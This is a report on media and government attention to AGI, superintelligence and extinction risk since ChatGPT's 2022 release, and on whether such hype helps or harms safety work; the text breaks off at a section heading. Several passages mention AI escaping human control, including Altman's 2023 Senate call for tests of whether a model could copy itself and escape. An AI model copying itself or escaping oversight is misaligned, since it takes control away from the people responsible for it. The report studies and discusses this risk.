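# Public and government attention to AGI and superintelligence since 2022, and whether hype about future AI helps or harms safety work

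## What AGI, superintelligence and hype mean, and what is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. For decades, researchers discussed these ideas mostly among themselves. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Newspapers, parliaments and eventually election campaigns then began to discuss what happens if machines match or outdo people, and with it existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

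People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether this publicity has made it any safer. Some think governments would have done nothing without it. Others think it drew attention away from AI's present harms, such as discrimination, fraud, lost jobs and harm to children. Others say it pushed companies and states into a race, or damaged safety researchers' credibility through predictions that failed. Some suspect that the warnings mainly help sell AI, and that critics add to this when they attack AI companies but repeat their claims about how powerful it is (a habit known as criti-hype).

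### Rival definitions of AGI

Most people who use the term AGI mean a machine with broad abilities at roughly the human level, but they disagree about how to tell when one exists. The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a test about the labour market, so software that did the work of most accountants and programmers would go a long way towards passing it, whatever else it could not do.

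Drawing on psychology, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They split intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories, weighted each at 10%, and adapted psychological tests made for people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the score does not predict how many jobs a system could take over.

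A third definition came from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to define that point. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported the next year, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies gave an independent panel of experts the job of verifying any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they agreed on payments that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. The Decoder noted that leaders of both companies had meanwhile been publicly calling AGI a "pointless" or "nonsensical" term.

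Whether AGI has already arrived depends heavily on how it is defined. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that it had, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 was barely a quarter of the way there that same year. Forecasts also vary with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones are 69 years apart, yet a newspaper might well report both as AGI. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since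 Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions.

A term this elastic is useful to promoters. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI thus got its headline without making a testable claim. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no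 generally accepted test exists.

Critics can also benefit from how loosely the word is defined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. But a system could fail at many such things and still meet the test in OpenAI's charter. People who warn about AGI can likewise use the economic meaning when they argue that it is near and the superhuman one when they argue that it is deadly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore treats AGI as a contested concept in the philosopher W. B. Gallie's sense, meaning that the rival parties know they disagree about the word and each uses the disagreement to its own advantage.

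Superintelligence is somewhat more clearly defined, at least on paper. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade systems by the share of skilled humans they beat across a wide range of non-physical tasks. As Todd summarises the grades in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats half of skilled people, an "expert" one beats 90%, and a superintelligent one beats all of them. How general a system is and how good it is are separate questions. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In practice, speakers switch between the terms. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) uses "superintelligence" when describing the danger of a few companies holding power and "AGI" when stating OpenAI's mission, without defining either term.

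### Who discussed these ideas before ChatGPT

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic worry in 1965. A machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same, in what he called an intelligence explosion. This is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. From around 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such a system would be dangerous unless its makers first solved the problem of giving it the right goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought that argument to a wider readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The people trying to build such systems and the people worried about them came from the same small circle. Shane Legg proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" in an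 email discussion that included Yudkowsky, and the group settled on it in 2002, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Brockman and others started OpenAI in 2015, with the stated aim of ensuring that advanced AI benefited everyone.

Outsiders took little notice. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on military technology, but Legg's group heard of it only about eight years later. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". There were exceptions, such as Stephen Hawking's widely reported 2014 warning that AI could end the human race. But when OpenAI published its charter, The Next Web's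 *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) still had to explain to technology enthusiasts what AGI was. Eight days later Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified before a US House committee. He introduced OpenAI as a non-profit research company, gave a program that plays the video game Dota 2 as an example of its work, and said he hoped the conversation would continue.

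### Hype, and how expectations act on the present

Hype here means public claims about a technology's future, whether promises or warnings, that go beyond the evidence. Many scholars use the word more narrowly, for salesmanship. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes hype as exaggerated talk designed to persuade people that a technology is desirable and inevitable, and coins "deep hype" for promises too far ahead for anyone to check. The wider sense is more useful for judging publicity about AI, since a forecast of extinction can go beyond the evidence as easily as a forecast of abundance.

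Sociologists study such claims in a field called the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. Its central idea is that a claim about a technology's future attracts money, allies and rules in the present, so it has effects even if it is false. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) stresses the period before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investors must keep paying. For example, a founder might promise a machine that no one can inspect. Investors who fear missing out pay for computers and engineers. Rivals notice the spending and announce their own plans, and officials who notice both begin to draft subsidies or laws. By then, many people have jobs, budgets or reputations that depend on the promise.

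OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft fits this pattern fairly well. Willison recalls that OpenAI announced in 2019 that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The phrase described existing software in terms of AGI, which did not exist. The term's vagueness also helped. Belsunces Gonçalves argues, drawing on earlier studies, that a technology with broad and ill-defined uses can survive disappointment because its promoters can rename it or give it a new goal, while the makers of a drug like insulin find it much harder to recover from failure.

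None of this settles whether a particular claim about AI is false. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, holds that early hype often far exceeds what a technology eventually delivers, but its examples come from fields like stem cells and nanotechnology, and AI may or may not follow the same pattern. Hindsight is of limited help because expectations can affect whether they come true. The promise of AGI may attract the investment that pays for building it. A warning may prompt precautions that prevent the disaster, and the person who gave it then looks foolish. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K date bug, and when little broke on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the alarm had been unwarranted. The fair test of hype is whether a claim went beyond the evidence at the time, even if it later turns out to be right.

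### Attention, concern, belief and action

Arguments about publicity often treat attention, concern, accurate belief and action as one thing. Attention is how much people notice and discuss a subject, measured for example by counting articles or parliamentary speeches. Concern is how worried people say they are. Accurate belief means that their picture of the technology fits the evidence. Action is what they then do, such as passing laws, spending money, or taking or refusing jobs.

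Attention, concern, salience, accurate belief and government action can each occur without the others. A person may read about superintelligence every week and find it merely entertaining. Another may tell a pollster that she is very worried about AI but vote based on food prices. Her concern is high, but the issue's salience, meaning its importance to her relative to other issues, is low. Someone else may worry a great deal about robots like those in films, which is concern without accurate belief. A government may restrict sales of advanced chips because it fears a rival state, even if hardly any voters are worried about AI. A study that finds more attention or concern therefore has not shown a benefit to safety.

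In this report, "safety work" means technical research on making AI systems safe, testing by people independent of the developer, rules that bind developers, and safety practice inside the companies. Quantity alone is a poor measure of it. A law may have no one to enforce it, and a company may double its safety staff but improve its models so fast that the staff fall further behind. To judge the effect of hype, we would need to know how much safety work would exist, and how good it would be, if talk of AGI and superintelligence had not spread beyond the people who already discussed them. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to come from looking separately at each way publicity might help or harm safety work.

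| Channel | How it would work | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Coverage of future AI puts its risks among the matters officials deal with. | Hearings, summits and bills follow the coverage and cite it. | Officials had already begun, or drop the subject within weeks. |
| Money and talent | Publicity brings donors and researchers into safety. | Safety budgets and teams grow faster than AI development. | The new money and people go into building AI. |
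| Political permission to regulate | Public worry lets politicians impose rules that companies resist. | Legislators pass binding rules over industry objections. | Worry stays high while rules stall or remain voluntary. |
| Distraction | Talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. | People who read extinction warnings care less about present harms, or work on those harms loses funds. | Both kinds of concern rise together. |
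| Racing | The idea of AGI as a decisive prize makes companies and states hurry. | Leaders cite the prize when they cut testing or loosen rules. | Rivals agree on limits, or would have hurried anyway for ordinary profit. |
| Lost credibility | Failed predictions make people discount later warnings. | Trust in those who gave the warnings drops after a missed date, and officials cite the miss. | Trust holds up, or events bear the warnings out. |
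| Capture by industry | Companies use fear to obtain rules that protect the leading firms. | Large developers lobby for licences that small rivals cannot afford, and get them. | Large developers fight the rules, or bear most of their cost. |

Concern about a race to AGI predates the publicity since 2022. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It also wrote that advocating for safety would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge. A company can thus cite the danger of AGI as a reason both to do safety research and to build faster, so it is hard to attribute only one of these to fear of AGI.

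Two of the harms also partly conflict. A government that believes AGI is close may well join a race to build it, while a government that has stopped believing the forecasts has less reason to race or to regulate. Both can happen, but to different audiences or at different times, so the dates of events matter. The effects of hype are also hard to separate from those of the products themselves. AI systems improved quickly after 2022, and a minister who took up AI safety in 2023 may have been reacting to her own use of ChatGPT rather than to anyone's forecast of superintelligence.

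## November 2022 to mid-2023: extinction warnings reach the press

### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and newspaper coverage of AI grew every month that winter. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023), a count of headlines, links the rise from December to March partly to product launches. In February, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to some users. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. On average, 132 articles a month mentioned AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release, and 842 a month did in the six months after.

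People were therefore already reading a great deal about AI when the first organised warning appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an open letter dated 22 March and released a week later. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up the institute, which Fortune (2023) described as one of the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also set out a longer programme for governments: new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on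 AI-made content, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter covered more than extinction. One of its four questions was about propaganda, one was about jobs, and two were about machines that might replace people or escape their control. It also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, to which the signatories replied, "That point is now."

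Within days the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, both signed. The total is a poor measure of expert opinion because anyone could add a name through a web form. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that pranksters had added people who never signed, and that some real signatories had qualified their support. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) still described the signatories as "more than 30,000 experts".

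OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report on 29 March. In April, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. On the day of its release, he published an article in TIME magazine arguing that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction at the daily briefing.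 People in the room laughed, and she answered by pointing to the administration's existing work on AI.

### May 2023: Hinton, the White House and the Senate

Officials and reporters found Geoffrey Hinton harder to dismiss. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and had spent a decade at Google. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He also spoke of fake images and text, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and said that Google had behaved responsibly. Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and he asked for no particular law. His contribution was his change of mind, which was harder to attribute to ignorance of the technology or a wish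 to sell it.

Three days later Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. Harris told them they had a moral and legal duty to make their products safe, but no one at the meeting announced a pause. The administration announced $140 million for new AI research institutes, a public test of leading models at a hackers' conference that summer, and forthcoming guidance on the government's own use of AI. Its published concerns were mostly safety, privacy, civil rights and jobs.

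On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee, five years after OpenAI's Jack Clark had needed to explain to a House committee what the company was. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, opened with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, also asked for a new agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not remember large companies coming to the Senate and pleading for regulation.

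The hearing brought a prominent AGI developer before Congress on national television, but extinction came up mainly through a misunderstanding. Blumenthal read out an old sentence of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Later in the hearing, Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". The other senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, privacy and children.

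In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, along with disinformation and national security.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. The statement named no policy or date and did not define AGI, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a blog post with the same title, praised this narrowness and noted that Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign the March pause letter, signed too. Companies that would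 have had to stop work under the March letter could also sign, because the new statement required nothing of them.

The warning's wording became stronger on its way to the newspapers. The signatories said that the risk deserved the kind of priority that nuclear war receives. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", sounds like a claim about the size of the danger rather than the attention it deserves, though the signatories had not estimated its size. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* printed the signatories' sentence in full and pointed out that its preamble was more than twice as long.

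Politicians quickly took up the warning. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026, *AI going rogue?*). Sunak invited other governments to what became the Bletchley summit.

### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Extinction warnings made up less of the news than it could easily have seemed in May 2023, according to an article count that Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies journalism at Northwestern University, helped to produce. Before the count, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* had quoted him complaining of the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

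*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI that 168 outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 16,312 of them as reporting a negative effect of AI and summarised each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest using their definitions. An article could fall into several categories.

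| Category | Share of articles reporting harm | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election misinformation, damage to journalism |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy, discrimination, copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images, abuse, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI |
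| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy, water, mining |

About 1,180 articles therefore raised existential risk, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team collected. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles reporting harm. These figures are approximate. The researchers dropped six other categories because GPT-4o labelled them badly, and in some of the categories they kept, more than a third of its labels differed from the human ones. Still, errors on that scale could hardly turn 7% into a majority. A better objection is that counting articles ignores prominence. One front-page story about Hinton may well have reached more people than fifty reports on copyright. An average over almost three years also obscures a peak that lasted weeks.

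Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, starting six months before it and ending on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. They used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, and who takes part in it. The share of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other situations. The researchers then read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Part of the increase came from concrete misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams, and part came from broad or unspecified threats. These threats rose from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This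 is the study's closest category to existential risk, but it includes vague references to "the dangers of AI" as well as predictions of extinction.

In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) put 20.0% of American articles on AI's harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and human extinction, so the figure overstates how many articles were about extinction. Within that category, left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about weak safeguards and right-leaning ones about extinction.

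For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) had three researchers code 74 opinion articles about AI that leading Swedish newspapers printed up to October 2023. Eleven argued mainly about long-term or existential risk, 31 argued mainly about short-term risk, and 32 made no central argument about risk. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles, but no politician or computer scientist wrote any of the eleven on long-term or existential risk. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of those, including four by a single mathematician. The sample is small and only partly from the ChatGPT period, but it suggests that a few determined academics can get existential risk onto the opinion pages without getting politicians to write about it.

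North American readers may also have mistaken their newspapers' generally negative tone for a judgement about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. North American articles drew cautionary lessons from AI more often, but they were also more negative in general. Piper and Pearman estimated the chance of a negative tone at 33.1% for North American articles on AI and 40.8% for those on other subjects. When they controlled for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions fell from about 15 percentage points to 5.

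The count with the most recent data comes from a finance paper, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which searched The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2025 for articles containing both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, climbing most sharply after 2022. Because this crude search would also count articles about investors' fears for AI shares, Shen grouped the articles into topics, discarded those with little about harm from AI, and matched the rest to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. The topics fitted privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social or environmental harm. None fitted the category for failures of AI systems themselves, which would include loss of control. Some headlines mentioned extinction, but it had not become a separate theme in the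 newspaper by the end of 2025, so its coverage of AI risk apparently grew without shifting towards existential risk.

These counts stop before September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people in more senior positions had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

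### The case for publicity

The people who organised the letters expected critics to accuse them of hype. Many critics replied that the warnings distracted from harm already happening. The organisers' simplest reason for going public was that officials cannot act on a risk they have not heard of. Ministers have limited time and take up what journalists, voters and colleagues bring to them. Before 2023 hardly anybody raised superintelligence with them, and a civil servant who did might have damaged his career. The Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter had voiced "a huge undercurrent of concern" among researchers, business leaders and policymakers, and had added to the momentum for action.

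In its preamble to the statement, the Center for AI Safety gave a subtler aim, which was to "create common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge, in the technical sense, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a hundred professors each worry privately about extinction but believe the others would find the worry ridiculous, none of them speaks, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. The organisers might learn about the worry from a private survey, but that would not change what the professors believe about one another. With a public list of names, the professors can see that others share their worry. The next professor to speak then takes a smaller risk, and a politician who repeats the warning can cite Hinton and Bengio. On this view, the statement's lack of content was an advantage, because fewer people would have signed a detailed plan.

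Advocates also argued that laws take years to pass, so officials who waited for unmistakable evidence of danger would act too late. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. By then, AI had gone from a specialist subject to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The Future of Life Institute accepted that its proposals would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would help to "channel the political will". The institute's precedent was the moratorium that biologists observed on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, while they worked out safety rules at the Asilomar conference.

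When asked whether the letter simply fuelled hype, the institute replied that it assumed AGI was possible and closer than many people expected. It said this assumption might be wrong, but that if it was right, the consequences would be profound. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, just as it is reasonable to buy fire insurance without being certain of a fire. But the same argument could be made for any sufficiently terrible prediction, so it doesn't establish how much attention this one deserved. The letter was also bolder than the later explanation. It described current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", although the model in question later fell far short on the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues.

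### What the warnings achieved, and why the dates prove little

The pause letter failed in its main request, as no leading company announced a pause and no government imposed a moratorium. Google said on 10 May that it was already training Gemini, its next large model. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter, and he launched it publicly in July. Altman came closest to complying when he told the Senate that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so within six months. He did not present this as a response to the letter, and nobody outside the company could verify it.

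The failure counts against the organisers' belief that the companies would privately like a pause but feared their competitors, so that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. The letter gave the companies a respectable occasion to make that commitment, and none did. Perhaps they did not want a pause, or perhaps none would move first without a guarantee that the others would follow, which only a government could have enforced. In either case, publicity alone was not enough. The argument about time has the same weakness. Early attention helps slow institutions only if it lasts until they act, and by March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why everyone had stopped talking about the apocalypse.

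Events gave more support to the case for common knowledge. Before 2023 it would have been odd for a head of government to mention existential threats from AI, and within months Sunak and von der Leyen had both done so. Publicity about the danger of AGI also gave an audience to both the people warning about it and the people building it. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had both advised on the pause letter, and in July they testified before the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman. But the first invitations to the White House and Downing Street went to the companies.

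The meetings came after the letters, but this doesn't show that the letters caused them, because governments were already working on AI policy. UNESCO's member states had agreed an ethical framework for AI in 2021, the White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, and Congress had ordered the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk before ChatGPT existed. The institute encouraged people to infer a causal link by noting that, in the week of its letter, a policy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases and UNESCO called on governments to adopt its framework.

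On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT, one of the few compulsory stops of the period. Although the announcement came two days after the release of a letter demanding a halt to AI development, the regulator acted under privacy law, citing a leak of users' data on 20 March, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal information and the absence of age checks. OpenAI made changes and the service returned about four weeks later.

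The letters and meetings may have been responses to the AI products themselves rather than to press coverage. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, eight days before the date on the pause letter. The meetings may also have increased coverage of AI, since a White House meeting is news. Ryazanov and colleagues found that AI coverage referred more often to executives and political leaders after ChatGPT's release.

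Better evidence comes from at least one case in which officials acted and named the warning as a reason. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, among them the lead negotiators of the AI Act, published an open letter responding to the call for a pause. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules for the most powerful general-purpose models within the Act, and asked Biden and von der Leyen to convene a world summit on AI. The warning may have changed what they thought the Act should cover, but it did not put AI on their agenda, since they were already two years into writing the law.

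## 2023 to 2025: do warnings about future AI distract from present harms?

Some of the first people to object to the pause letter were researchers whose work it cited. In 2021 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had published a paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. Within days of the letter's release, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks on AI-made media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said the letter addressed none of the harms AI companies were already causing, and listed exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This criticism was a little unfair, because the letter did raise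 propaganda and lost jobs, though mostly as future problems. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The statement called for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and make them responsible for their products' outputs.

The complaint that warnings about future AI distract from present harms spread along with the warnings. After Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to the problems of today. In June the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes the editorial at length in order to attack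 it in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). By his account, the editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". By November Nick Clegg of Meta, which builds large AI models itself, was also saying that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems.

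The concern that warnings about future AI distract from present harms is also older than ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that vivid stories about AGI made it easy to talk about, but did not make it the greatest risk.

Few of the critics explained how talk of one danger would reduce attention to another. One exception was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and three other AI researchers. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a loud enough alarm can focus a whole society on one issue. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects would lose attention. Extinction warnings might draw attention away from biased software or from unrelated subjects such as sport.

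The distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, combines several claims about different groups. Members of the public might worry less about fraud or discrimination after hearing that AI could kill them. Officials and journalists might give extinction time and coverage that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Donors and researchers might move their money and careers away from present harms. An experiment can test the effect on public worry, but evidence for the other effects has to come from agendas, laws and budgets. Each claim requires that talk of existential risk cause the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper that examines the argument premise by premise, finds this causal step the weakest.

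### Does worry run out?

The claim about the public resembles the finite pool of worry, an idea from climate psychology. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. On this theory, people can only worry so much, so when one worry grows, others shrink. The 2008 recession seemed to support the theory, since concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States as people began to fear for their jobs. Some of them apparently reduced their worry about climate change by doubting that it was real or serious.

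The theory did poorly in a much harder test, the COVID-19 pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

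Attention to climate change did fall. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets sent from Britain, and the share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began, even though people were about as worried about climate change as before. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which Weber herself co-wrote, also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but that worry about climate change did not fall.

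Studies disagree about whether new worries crowd out old ones. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, but a rise across several other European countries. It also cites an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered Europeans' support for climate policy. In the paper's own survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023, just over half said the war had changed their lives completely, yet nearly half were rather or very worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. Without a survey of the same people before the invasion, we can't tell whether the war had lowered that figure, but the result suggests that many people could still worry about climate change during the war.

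If attention is scarcer than worry, any distraction caused by extinction warnings is more likely to affect newsrooms and ministries than the public. The theory of a finite pool of worry also fits the AI case awkwardly. It holds that immediate threats push out distant, abstract ones. Losing a job to software is an immediate threat and extinction is an abstract one, so present harms should crowd out existential risk, which is the opposite of what the critics argue.

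Psychologists also have a rival theory that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this affect generalisation. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may then pay closer attention to the AI screening her job application.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

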